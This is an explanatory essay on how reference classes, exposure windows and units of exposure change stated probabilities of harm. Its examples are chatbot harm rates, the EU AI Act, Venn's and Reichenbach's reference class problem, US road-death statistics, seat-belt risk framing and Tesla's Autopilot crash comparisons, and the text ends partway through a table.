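# Reference classes and exposure windows in stating probabilities of AI-related harm

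## What does a probability of harm need besides a number?

A probability of harm from an AI system has a definite meaning only if it comes with a reference class and an exposure window. The reference class is the set of cases in which the harm is counted, such as all queries to a chatbot, all of its adult users, or all automated taxis in one city. The exposure window is the period over which the harm is counted.

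If someone says that a chatbot's "chance of harm is one in a million," they may mean the risk per query, the risk to each user per year, or the risk that the whole service harms anybody in a deployment-year, which is one year of operation across all its users. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the example of a medium-sized platform with 1,000 daily users who each send about ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year in total. Suppose the same 1,000 people use it all year and every query carries the same risk, independently of the others. If the figure is per query, the platform causes three to four harms in an average year, has about a 97% chance of causing at least one harm in a year, and exposes each user to a yearly risk of about 1 in 274. If the figure is per user per year, the platform causes one harm about every thousand years on average, and if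 it is per deployment-year, harm occurs about once every million years.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems, leaves the same gap. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that one first has to settle which event the probability refers to. Harm can be improbable in any single interaction but far more likely to occur at least once in a year of interactions. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who may choose their own method of calculation could use that choice to get a system into a lower risk category. Choosing a favorable event looks like one of the easier ways to do this.

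### The basic terms

The table below defines the quantities that a statement about harm can involve. The examples all describe one invented year on the platform with 1,000 users and 3.65 million queries.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event | The outcome that someone counts, with the rule that decides whether it occurred | A user takes a wrong dose of a medicine after following an answer, and two doctors who read the log agree on this: 73 cases |
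| Exposure | The amount of opportunity for harm to occur | 3.65 million queries |
| Unit of exposure | The unit in which one counts exposure | One query; counted in user-years, the same exposure is 1,000 |
| Exposure window | The period over which one counts exposure and harm | 1 January to 31 December |
| Rate | Harm events divided by units of exposure | 73 ÷ 3.65 million = 20 per million queries |
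| Cumulative risk | The probability that a given person or system meets at least one harm event within a window | 60 of the 1,000 users took at least one wrong dose: 6% over the year |
| Prevalence | The share of a population, or of messages, that shows a condition within a window | 700 of one week's 70,000 queries ask about a dose: 1% |
| Expected count | The average number of harm events in a window, which can exceed one | At 20 per million queries, 1.4 in an average week |

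Some of these quantities are easy to confuse. The rate per user-year here is 73 ÷ 1,000, or 7.3%, while the cumulative risk is 6%, because some users took a wrong dose more than once. The 1% prevalence is a share of messages about doses, most of which hurt nobody. An expected count of 1.4 cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

A count of harms, such as 73 wrong doses, is not enough to compare one chatbot with another. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue this from crash reports on automated cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A system that covers more miles or serves more users has more opportunities to fail, so its count can rise while its reliability stays the same. They treat this exposure as part of what an evaluation should measure, rather than as a correction added afterwards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026)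 also uses exposure to distinguish a system that has become more dangerous from one that has only become more popular. Exposure is often hard to measure in practice because, for most kinds of AI harm, usage data either do not exist or are not public.

### One case, many classes

Even with a clearly defined harm event and good usage data, someone has to decide which cases to count together, and any single case belongs to many sets. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

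In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn illustrated the reference class problem with John Smith, a thirty-year-old pauper who has consumption (tuberculosis). In Venn's invented statistics, 99 in 100 men aged thirty survive another year, as do 19 in 20 paupers of that age and one in three consumptives. Smith belongs to all three groups, so his chance of dying within the year could be given as 1%, 5% or 67%, even if all three frequencies are correct.

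Venn thought choosing a reference class was only mildly difficult when the classes are nested. Smith, for example, may be a man, an Englishman, and a farmer from Suffolk. Venn preferred the narrower class because its members resemble Smith more closely, unless it held too few people for a stable average. The choice is harder when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, and that nine in ten consumptives who move there benefit. These figures support opposite predictions for a consumptive Englishman, and only a separate count of consumptive English people in Madeira would settle the matter. Most people would guess that the state of a man's lungs affects his health more than his birthplace does. Venn agreed, but noted that this guess relies on knowledge from outside the figures.

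He saw no contradiction between the two averages, since each describes a long series of people, not Smith himself. An insurer could set premiums by either table and be right in the long run. But publishing a risk figure can change the population it describes. If consumptives learned that they would get better terms by declaring their illness, they would declare it, and the English table would stop being accurate because the mix of people left under it would change.

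The standard advice comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as a long-run frequency. In 1949 he recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrowing the class quickly leaves too little data. Suppose the chatbot with 20 wrong doses per million queries receives 5,000 queries a year from teenagers asking about medicines late at night. At the general rate, the expected number of wrong doses in this class is 0.1 a year. The operator would then see none in about nine years out of ten, even if teenagers at night were no safer than anybody else.

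Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, describes where Reichenbach's rule fails altogether. Taken to its limit, the rule leads to a class that contains only the case in question, where the frequency is always 0 or 1. The rule also doesn't cover overlapping classes. Thorn's example is Flint, a neighbour's dachshund. Sixty per cent of small-breed dogs and forty per cent of boarhounds live at least twelve years. Dachshunds belong to both classes, but nobody has figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach's answer was to make no judgement. Thorn finds it reasonable to conclude that the probability of Flint living that long is between 0.4 and 0.6. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, returned to this case of two well-measured classes with a poorly measured overlap.

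The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a rule for narrow classes with thin data. Figures for the narrow class override those for the wide class only if the wide class's value falls outside the range that the narrow data allow. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a degree, and that we know only that the share among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Then 25% remains the best figure for a particular southern Californian. Thorn argues that the rule is too permissive, because it allows some inferences that better information should overrule. In practice, the rule is still better than switching to a narrow class simply because it is narrow.

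Kyburg also noticed that one can construct a reference class to get the probability one wants. For example, one could group Flint with all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. That class is narrow and includes Flint, and almost none of its members reach twelve. An operator would be doing much the same thing if it read the incident reports and then defined "ordinary use" to exclude the incidents.

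### Would another meaning of probability help?

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the reference class problem arise under the other main definitions of probability as well as the frequency definition. On the classical view, a probability is the share of favourable cases among equally possible ones, so somebody has to list the cases. On the logical view, it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence is included. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, which depends on the features included in the set-up. On the subjectivist view, it is a person's degree of belief, but if those beliefs have to fit frequencies, the person must still choose which frequencies to use.

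Some interpretations of probability do avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist who requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, for example, needs no reference class. Hájek objects that such accounts leave it unclear why anybody should act on a probability. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat a probability as a degree of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty remains, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape the belief.

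Hájek split the problem into a metaphysical question, what the probability of the event really is, and an epistemological one, which class a person should use. He thought the metaphysical question disappears once we accept that every probability is the probability of one thing, A, *given* another, B. Textbooks usually start with P(A) and define the conditional probability P(A | B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Hájek proposed treating P(A | B) as basic instead. On this view, John Smith's probability of dying this year is 1% given that he is a man of thirty and 67% given that he is consumptive. These figures don't conflict, just as a town's distances from two different cities don't, and he has no probability of dying this year that isn't conditional on something.

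Hájek conceded that the epistemological question remains. A doctor treating Smith still has to act on some figure. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a reference class problem at all, arguing that people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering them in events. That may be right about what probabilities are, but it is little help to someone who must choose a model before setting a premium or approving a release.

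Hájek's proposal implies that anyone who publishes a probability of harm should always state the condition. The invented statement might become, "Given a query that an adult sent in English to this version of the chatbot during 2026, the probability that the user took a wrong dose as a result, in the judgement of two doctors, was one in a million." A reader can now see that the figure may not apply to a fifteen-year-old writing in Portuguese.

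### One person or many

Insurers, hospitals and AI companies usually run a model that assigns a probability to each of thousands or millions of people. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that the arbitrariness of each prediction does not accumulate across so many people. The individual problem is to find one person's probability, such as the probability that Alice dies within the next 12 months. The problem at scale arises when two models fit all the available statistics equally well but often give substantially different predictions. Roth and Tolbert hold that data can never remove the individual problem but can make the problem at scale as small as one likes.

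The argument uses the disagreement itself as a reference class. Suppose that two hospital models predict each patient's chance of readmission, and that they differ by more than some tolerance ε on at least a fraction ε of patients. Those patients fall into two groups, those for whom the first model gives the higher figure and those for whom the second does. The larger group contains at least ε/2 of all patients. Within it, the two models' average predictions are more than ε apart, so at least one average must differ from the group's actual readmission rate by more than ε/2. Shifting that model's predictions for the group toward the observed rate lowers its average squared error. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so repeating the procedure eventually leaves the models differing by more than ε on less than a fraction ε of patients.

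Roth and Tolbert estimate that correcting two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1 takes about 34,000 data points. With 95% confidence, the corrected models then agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases. The 34,000 figure comes from a scaling formula that leaves out constant factors, so it is only a rough order of magnitude.

This is a strong result for hospital readmission, which is common, but it is less useful for rare harms. When the true risk is one in a thousand, a tolerance of 0.05 is useless because a model that predicts no risk for anybody would already be within it. The required data grow steeply as the tolerance shrinks. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a squared error of 0.001, the same formula gives about three billion data points. The theorem also assumes that the data come from the population to which the predictions will apply, so figures from last year's users apply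 to this year's users only if the two groups are similar. These limits don't contradict Roth and Tolbert's main claim, but they mean that the result is most reassuring for frequent outcomes.

### Which population, and how long

Alice's probability of dying within the next 12 months depends on both the group the insurer places her in and the length of the window. These two choices are easy to confuse because changing either one can change the probability. Venn's men of thirty have a 1% chance of dying within a year. Over ten years, their chance rises to nearly 10% if the yearly risk stays constant. For consumptives, the chance of dying within one year is 67%. Somebody who hears only "10%" cannot tell whether it describes ordinary men over a decade or a sicker group over a single year, and the two call for different responses.

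A longer exposure window gives the same people more opportunity to come to harm, while a different reference class changes which people are counted. Someone comparing two systems therefore has to hold one of these choices fixed while varying the other, and keep the unit of exposure the same. Road-safety researchers, for example, have long argued over whether to measure exposure in miles or hours.

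In a running service the choices do affect each other, because people come and go. The calculation for the invented chatbot assumed that the same 1,000 people used it every day. Suppose instead that 5,000 different people use it over the year, with 1,000 active on any given day. The platform still handles 3.65 million queries, and at one harm per million queries it still causes between three and four harms a year. But the average user now sends 730 queries instead of 3,650, so the average yearly risk per user drops from about 1 in 274 to about 1 in 1,370, even though the chatbot is no safer. Systems can also change during a window. If the developer replaces the underlying model in June, a figure for the whole year mixes two systems, and an estimate of the current system's risk can use only the data since June, roughly half the total.

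## How does driving risk change with the unit in which it is stated?

Driving is a clear example of how the choice of unit changes a stated risk, because the US has recorded both road deaths and exposure for about a century. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024. It divides that number by four measures of exposure.

| Unit of exposure | Total in 2024 | Death rate | One death for every |
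|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle mile | 3,294 billion | 1.19 per 100 million | 84 million miles |
| Resident | 340.1 million | 11.54 per 100,000 | 8,700 residents |
| Registered vehicle | 309.3 million | 12.69 per 100,000 | 7,900 vehicles |
| Licensed driver | 239.8 million | 16.37 per 100,000 | 6,100 drivers |

A vehicle mile is one vehicle travelling one mile, however many people it carries.

None of these rates is the risk that a particular driver will die, because they count everyone killed in crashes. In 2024, 8,553 of the dead (22%) were pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside motor vehicles, and many others were passengers. The rate of 1 in 6,100 per licensed driver divides all deaths by the number of licensed drivers, so it isn't a driver's chance of dying in a year.

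Only an estimate is available for 2025 so far. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, the second-lowest rate on record after 1.08 in 2014. But dividing those deaths by the 2024 population gives about 10.8 per 100,000 people, which is higher than in 2010, 2011, 2013 or 2014. Dividing them by the 2024 vehicle count gives about 11.8 per 100,000 registered vehicles.

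NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles. The right comparison is with the rate of 1.05 for the first half of 2025, not the 1.10 for all of 2025, because the rate has been lower in the first half than in the second in every year since at least 2014.

Sources can give different figures for the same rate because they count deaths or vehicles differently. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit organisation, counted 42,789 motor-vehicle deaths in 2024, 9% more than NHTSA. NHTSA's harm event is a death within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while the Council also includes later deaths and deaths in places such as driveways. The Federal Highway Administration's historical table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists the same 39,254 deaths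 as NHTSA but about 12 million fewer registered vehicles, so its rate is 13.19 per 100,000 vehicles instead of 12.69.

### When two measures disagree

Large trucks are involved in slightly fewer fatal crashes than passenger cars per mile driven, but almost twice as many per registered vehicle. According to NHTSA, 1.58 large trucks and 1.68 passenger cars were involved in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles driven by each type in 2024. For every 100,000 registered vehicles of each type, the figures were 32.45 trucks and 17.37 cars. The ranking reverses because the average truck covered about 20,500 miles that year and the average car about 10,300. Someone comparing the two for a journey of fixed length needs the rate per mile, while an insurer that charges a yearly premium for each vehicle needs the rate per vehicle.

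The comparison changes again if one counts only deaths among each vehicle's occupants. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 0.28 deaths of truck occupants per 100 million truck miles and 1.05 deaths of car occupants per 100 million car miles. By this measure trucks look nearly four times safer, but it leaves out people in other vehicles, who make up 70% of those killed in crashes with large trucks.

Motorcyclists die 27 times as often as car occupants per mile, but about six times as often per registered vehicle, because the average motorcycle travels only 2,400 miles a year.

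The unit can also change which of two states looks safer. In 2024 Wyoming had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and California had 1.20, but Wyoming had about 18 deaths per 100,000 residents and California about 10. The order reverses because Wyoming had roughly 16,600 vehicle miles of traffic per resident, twice California's figure. Some of that traffic was trucks and visitors passing through, and some of the dead were visitors, so the rate per resident doesn't describe residents alone.

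The per-mile ranking can also easily reverse from one year to the next, because Wyoming has so few deaths. It had 107 in 2024, and NHTSA estimates 124 for 2025, which raises Wyoming's rate to 1.26 while California's falls to 1.11, reversing the ranking. The per-resident gap is far too large to be reversed by an ordinary yearly change like this in a small state.

Comparisons between countries raise the same problem. *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (Zipper, 2026) cites International Transport Forum (ITF) figures of almost 12 road deaths per 100,000 inhabitants in the US, more than twice the rate in Australia, the Czech Republic, Israel or South Korea. ITF's *Road Safety Annual Report 2024* compares countries by road deaths per inhabitant, per registered vehicle and per unit of distance driven. Americans average about 9,700 vehicle miles per person a year, so a country with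 half the US death rate per person would have a higher death rate per mile if its people averaged less than about 4,800.

The clearest divergence over time between total deaths and deaths per mile came in the second quarter of 2020, when the first pandemic lockdowns sharply reduced traffic on US roads. Deaths fell by 0.3% from the same quarter of 2019, from 9,193 to 9,164, but deaths per 100 million miles rose by 31%, from 1.09 to 1.43. Hospitals would have handled about as many fatal crashes as before, while people who still had to drive to work faced a higher average risk per mile. The rise doesn't show that any given careful driver became 31% less safe, because emptier roads allowed higher speeds and the people who kept driving were not a random sample of all drivers.

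### How deaths per mile became the US standard

In the early years of motoring, newspapers mostly presented road deaths as individual tragedies or yearly totals. Itai Vardi of Boston University traced how this changed, and Streetsblog USA's *How America’s Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015) summarises his research. In 1922, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the "buzzwagon" for nearly 15,000 violent deaths in a year. Such headlines threatened the car industry, especially as the public tended to hold drivers responsible. The historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* describes how carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs worked to change how Americans thought about cars in cities.

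According to Vardi, the industry preferred to state deaths per mile in its publications, which emphasised improvements in safety and drew attention away from the growth in driving. However, its first official success was with deaths per vehicle, the measure preferred by the carmakers' trade association, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which Herbert Hoover had convened as Secretary of Commerce, adopted that measure in 1924. Deaths per mile were barely available at the time. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923.

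Carmakers liked deaths per vehicle as a measure in 1924, and FHWA's figures show why. Between 1913 and 1923, annual deaths more than quadrupled, from 4,079 to 17,870, but deaths per registered vehicle fell by 64% because the number of vehicles grew twelvefold. Over the next thirteen years, the measure stopped being favourable to them.

| | 1924 | 1937 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 18,400 | 37,819 | +106% |
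| Deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles | 104.47 | 125.82 | +20% |
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 17.55 | 14.00 | −20% |

The difference arose because people were driving each vehicle about 50% further by 1937. That year also had the highest death rate per person on record, 30.8 per 100,000 by the National Safety Council's count. Only the rate per mile showed progress, as it was lower than in any earlier year except 1932.

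Congress created NHTSA in 1970, and the agency adopted deaths per mile as its main measure. Vardi argues that it did so partly because the measure helped to show that its programmes were working. In an update, the agency called 1992 "a very good year for traffic safety" because the rate per mile was the lowest ever. About 39,250 people died that year. Almost the same number died in 2024 (39,254), but the rate had fallen by another third, from 1.75 to 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles.

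Whether those 32 years count as progress depends on what one thinks would otherwise have happened. At the 1992 death rate per mile, about 57,600 people would have died in 2024, so one could say that safer driving, vehicles and roads saved about 18,000 lives that year. Vardi criticises a related practice, in which agencies forecast deaths and describe the shortfall as lives saved. He thinks such forecasts make a certain number of deaths seem normal and leave out more radical options, such as less driving. The 18,000 figure has the same weakness because it treats the 3.3 trillion miles driven as fixed.

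The rate per mile is a useful measure even though the industry has an interest in it, because people drive to get somewhere and it is a reasonable guide to the risk of death on a journey. Without it, a recession that kept people at home would look like a success for road safety. But the rate per mile doesn't change if a city halves both its driving and its road deaths. For this reason, the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm* argues that the amount people travel is itself a risk factor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that deaths have fallen 64% per mile and 44% per person since 1975. The per-mile fall is larger because Americans now drive more per person.

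### Why dividing by miles does not remove the effect of mileage

People often divide deaths by miles driven to compare places or drivers with different amounts of travel. This works only if deaths rise in proportion to miles. If twice the traffic brings less than twice the deaths, the rate per mile falls as traffic grows, even if nobody has made the road safer.

Ezra Hauer, a Canadian traffic safety researcher, argued in *On Exposure and Accident Rate* (1995) that comparing crash rates at different levels of traffic is legitimate only where the expected number of crashes is proportional to traffic. Engineers can plot the crashes they expect on a road against the traffic it carries. The crash rate at any level of traffic is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. If the curve bends, this slope changes with the level of traffic.

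The *Highway Safety Manual*, a standard reference for US road engineers, contains curves of both kinds. For a junction with four arms and traffic lights on rural two-lane roads, its formula is:

expected crashes ∝ (traffic on the major road)^0.60 × (traffic on the minor road)^0.20

If traffic doubles on both roads, expected crashes rise by a factor of 2^0.80, or about 1.74. A junction with 10 crashes a year would then have about 17, and its rate per vehicle would fall by 13%. If the highway department had also repainted the junction, it might mistakenly attribute the whole drop in the rate to the repainting. For ordinary stretches of rural two-lane road, the same manual treats crashes as proportional to traffic, so crash rates can be compared fairly there.

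National road deaths don't closely follow miles driven either. In FHWA's table, vehicle miles fell by 2.5% and deaths by 17% between 2007 and 2009, during a recession. Miles also fell by 2.5% between 1973 and 1974, when an oil crisis led to a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and deaths fell by 16%. In 2020 miles fell by 11% and deaths rose by 7%. The speed of traffic and the mix of drivers changed along with the volume of traffic, so these aren't clean tests of Hauer's curves, but they do show that the death rate can change because of which miles people drive.

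Comparisons between drivers have a similar problem, which researchers call low-mileage bias. People who drive little tend to do most of their driving on local streets, with junctions, parked cars and pedestrians. People who drive a lot do many of their extra miles on motorways, where crashes per mile are much rarer. Suppose every driver has 6 crashes per million miles on streets and 2 per million on motorways. A retired driver covers 3,000 miles a year, all on streets. A commuter covers 3,000 miles a year on streets and 12,000 on motorways.

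| | Retired driver | Commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per year | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected crashes per year | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Crashes per million miles | 6.0 | 2.8 |

The retired driver and the commuter are equally safe on any given road. But compared with the commuter, the retired driver looks more than twice as dangerous per mile and less than half as dangerous per licensed driver per year. The same problem affects comparisons between human drivers and automated taxis that work mainly in cities.

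*Older Drivers Do Not Have a High Crash Risk* (Langford, Methorst and Hakamies-Blomqvist, 2006) tested for low-mileage bias using survey answers from 47,502 Dutch drivers. Among people who drove similar distances in a year, most drivers aged 75 or over were at least as safe as younger drivers. The exception was the roughly 10% of older drivers in the survey who drove less than 3,000 kilometres a year. Some of them may drive little because their health is failing, so the group's high crash rate could be real.

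These comparisons depend on how well people know their own mileage. Staplin, Gish and Joyce (2008) warned that people who drive little tend to underestimate their distance, while people who drive a lot overestimate it. Such errors would raise the apparent crash rate of low-mileage drivers and lower that of high-mileage drivers, exaggerating the difference between them. This bias is a good reason to distrust simple per-mile comparisons of older and younger drivers, but its size is uncertain. Death rates complicate the comparison further, because an eighty-year-old is more likely than a thirty-year-old to die in the same collision.

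### One trip or forty thousand

The unit also affects how people respond to a risk. In the 1970s most Americans knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) that about 1 in 3.5 million person-trips by car or truck ended in a death and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They suggested that people were thinking about one trip at a time. A driver who leaves the belt off almost always arrives safely and saves a little effort, which reinforces the habit.

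Officials think about millions of drivers and can be certain that more belt use will save lives. Slovic and colleagues thought that both sides had a point. They proposed closing the gap by stating the risk over a lifetime. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. If every trip carries the same risk independently of the others, the chance of a fatal crash during that time is

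1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011

They rounded this to 1 in 100. The same calculation gives about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. I also used this formula to get the invented chatbot's yearly risk per user. US roads have become much safer since then. At the 2024 death rate for vehicle occupants and motorcyclists, the average resident's risk over fifty years is about 1 in 220.

Slovic and colleagues already had some evidence that people disregard small probabilities. In an earlier experiment, participants managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each hazard had an average loss of about $495 and a premium of $500. Only 33% of participants insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose them the farm, while 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980. In their laboratory experiments, people also bought more insurance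 against rare losses when the researchers had them consider a longer period.

For the seat-belt study, the researchers recruited 38 men and 41 women through a University of Oregon newspaper. Most were students, and the median age was 21. They were randomly assigned to two groups, which did not differ beforehand in how often they wore belts or how effective they thought belts were. One group read the probabilities of death and injury for a single trip, and the other read the probabilities for 40,000 trips.

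| | Single trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their belt use to change (single trip) or increase (40,000 trips) | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few people. But the groups read different arguments as well as different numbers. The single-trip group read that the risk was so small that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the longer window. When participants later saw both versions, 80% found the one in favour of belts more convincing, but this comparison also mixed the numbers with the arguments.

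The study also measured only what people expected to do. Slovic and colleagues said they had no assurance that the new attitudes would last or change behaviour, since every safe trip would still reward people for not buckling up. They thought that if the attitudes faded, strictly enforced laws or automatic protection such as air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

Information alone had done little to raise seat belt use by the mid-1980s. *Determining Risks with Statistics*, a 1985 article that describes Slovic's hopes for the lifetime figures, puts belt use at only about one in seven people despite millions of dollars of advertising. That year Slovic published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* titled "Only New Laws Will Spur Seat-Belt Use". New York had just become the first state to require adults to wear belts, and every state except New Hampshire has since followed.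 NHTSA put belt use at 91.2% in 2024. Other things also changed in those forty years, but there is no comparable evidence that restating the odds got many people to buckle up.

The risk per trip also differs greatly between people who wear seat belts and people who don't, which the average doesn't show. In 2024, observers found about 9% of people unbelted, but among car and light-truck occupants who died and whose belt use was known, 48% were unbelted. The gap arises partly because belts protect people and partly because people who don't wear them tend to take other risks too. Someone deciding whether to buckle up needs the risk for each choice, which a lifetime figure of 1 in 100 for the average traveller doesn't provide.

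### Every day or every year

Chandran and Menon (2004) appeared to find the opposite of what Slovic and colleagues had found. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, they compared health messages that described a hazard as striking people "every day" or "every year". The daily version made readers rate their own risk higher and express stronger intentions to take precautions. Chandran and Menon's explanation was that the hazard seemed closer and more concrete when described by the day than by the year.

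Both results can hold because the two messages use the window differently. Slovic's participants read one person's probability of harm within the window, which rises as the window gets longer. Chandran and Menon's readers learned how often a hazard harms somebody in a large population. There, "every day" suggests that the hazard is frequent as well as near, and it doesn't prompt readers to work out their own small chance of harm that day.

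The 39,254 US road deaths in 2024 amount to about 107 a day, which sounds alarming. They also mean that the average resident's chance of dying on the road on a given day was about 1 in 3.2 million, which sounds negligible and is close to the figure that Slovic and colleagues gave for a single trip in the 1970s. The daily count and the individual risk both use an exposure window of one day.

The size of the number also affects how risky a statement seems. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier*, compared statements of the same death rate, such as "100 people die from cancer every day" and "36,500 people die from cancer every year". Participants tended to judge the yearly version riskier, apparently because they paid more attention to the larger number than to the longer period. An "every day" message may therefore be more alarming than an "every year" message when neither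 contains figures, but less alarming when both do, because the daily count is 365 times smaller.

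## How does the choice of comparison affect claims that automated cars crash less?

To show that an automated car crashes less than people do, a researcher needs the car's crash rate and a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of the human drivers it is compared with. Tesla sells cars that can steer themselves while a driver supervises, and Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. For both companies, the choice of comparison has changed the result by tens of percentage points, and in one Tesla case it turned a decrease in crashes into an increase.

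### Tesla's 40% fall in crashes

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, controls speed and steers with a feature called Autosteer, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. In January 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida drew attention to Autopilot, NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% once they had Autosteer.

NHTSA added up the miles driven and airbag deployments before and after Autosteer installation in the same group of 43,781 Teslas from the 2014 to 2016 model years. Some of these cars got Autosteer through a software update after their owners had already driven them.

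| | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployments | 86 | 192 |
| Miles | 64.8 million | 235.9 million |
| Deployments per million miles | 1.33 | 0.81 |

The second rate is 39% lower than the first. Even with perfect data, this difference would measure the effect of having Autosteer in the car, not of using it, because the miles after installation include miles that people drove by hand.

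NHTSA did not publish the miles or the deployments. Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company, asked for them in February 2017, sued in June and received them in November 2018. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, showed that Tesla had supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. The two readings matched for only 13% of the cars, so the exact mileage at installation was unknown for most of them.

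| Mileage data for the car | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before | Deployments after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both readings, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

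The other 135 cars had stranger gaps in their records and hardly affect the totals.

Much of the fall in the crash rate came from zeros in the table. NHTSA counted 18 airbag deployments before Autosteer in cars for which it counted no miles before Autosteer, which raised the "before" rate. Without the bottom two rows, the fall shrinks from 39% to about 11%.

The second row has a similar problem, because NHTSA left out about 59 million miles that those cars covered between their two readings. That is 2.6 times the mileage it counted for them before Autosteer. The group's crash rate rose by about 60% after installation if all the omitted miles came before it, but fell by 77% if they all came after.

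Only the first row has complete mileage. There the rate went up from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles, a rise of 59%.

This doesn't show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The rise is based on 96 deployments and is only just larger than chance would easily produce. Quality Control Systems Corp. also doubted the data, because its own model oddly showed fewer deployments in cars with more miles. The data left out cars that owners had scrapped before Autopilot became available. Automatic emergency braking and other features had also arrived before Autosteer, so only some of the earlier miles were driven with them. NHTSA could have used the same models without Autopilot as a control group, but it had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot. By May 2018 the agency was calling its own calculation "cursory".

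Insurance records showed a more modest result. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, but it found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### Tesla's miles between crashes

From 2018 to 2023, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average number of miles between crashes and compared them with an average for the whole US. This comparison makes Tesla's drivers appear to go almost three times as far between crashes even with Autopilot off. In 2022, Teslas without Autopilot averaged one crash about every 1.4 million miles. US police recorded 5.93 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles that year, or one every 540,000 miles.

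However, Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, while police reports also cover milder ones. A second mismatch makes Tesla look worse, because its figure counts each crashed Tesla while the national figure counts crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Counting vehicles on both sides would give one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles nationally and make Tesla look nearly five times as safe. Correcting only one of the two mismatches could therefore make the comparison less accurate.

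Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on to Teslas with it off avoids both mismatches, and the cars are similar in age and design. The roads still differ, as they did for the retired driver and the commuter. Goodall (2024) writes in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that people used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways until November 2022.

Suppose Teslas had 0.2 crashes per million miles on freeways and 0.6 on other roads, whether or not Autopilot was on. If drivers used Autopilot only on freeways, its crash rate would be 0.2. If 30% of the miles they drove by hand were on freeways, the rate without Autopilot would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. Autopilot would look 58% safer even though it had no effect. To correct for this, a researcher estimates the manual crash rate on each type of road, then averages those rates using Autopilot's mix of roads, which here gives 0.2 both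 with and without Autopilot. The same method works for driver age. Tesla doesn't publish its crashes by road type, so Goodall has used naturalistic driving studies, in which instruments record how ordinary people drive. He thinks they can only partly correct for the difference in roads.

Tesla has also changed its comparison group. Until early 2021 it reported separate rates for cars without Autopilot, depending on whether their active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, were on. In January 2023 it merged the two groups and revised the old figures. The table gives crashes per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2021.

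| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| No Autopilot, safety features on | 48.8 | merged |
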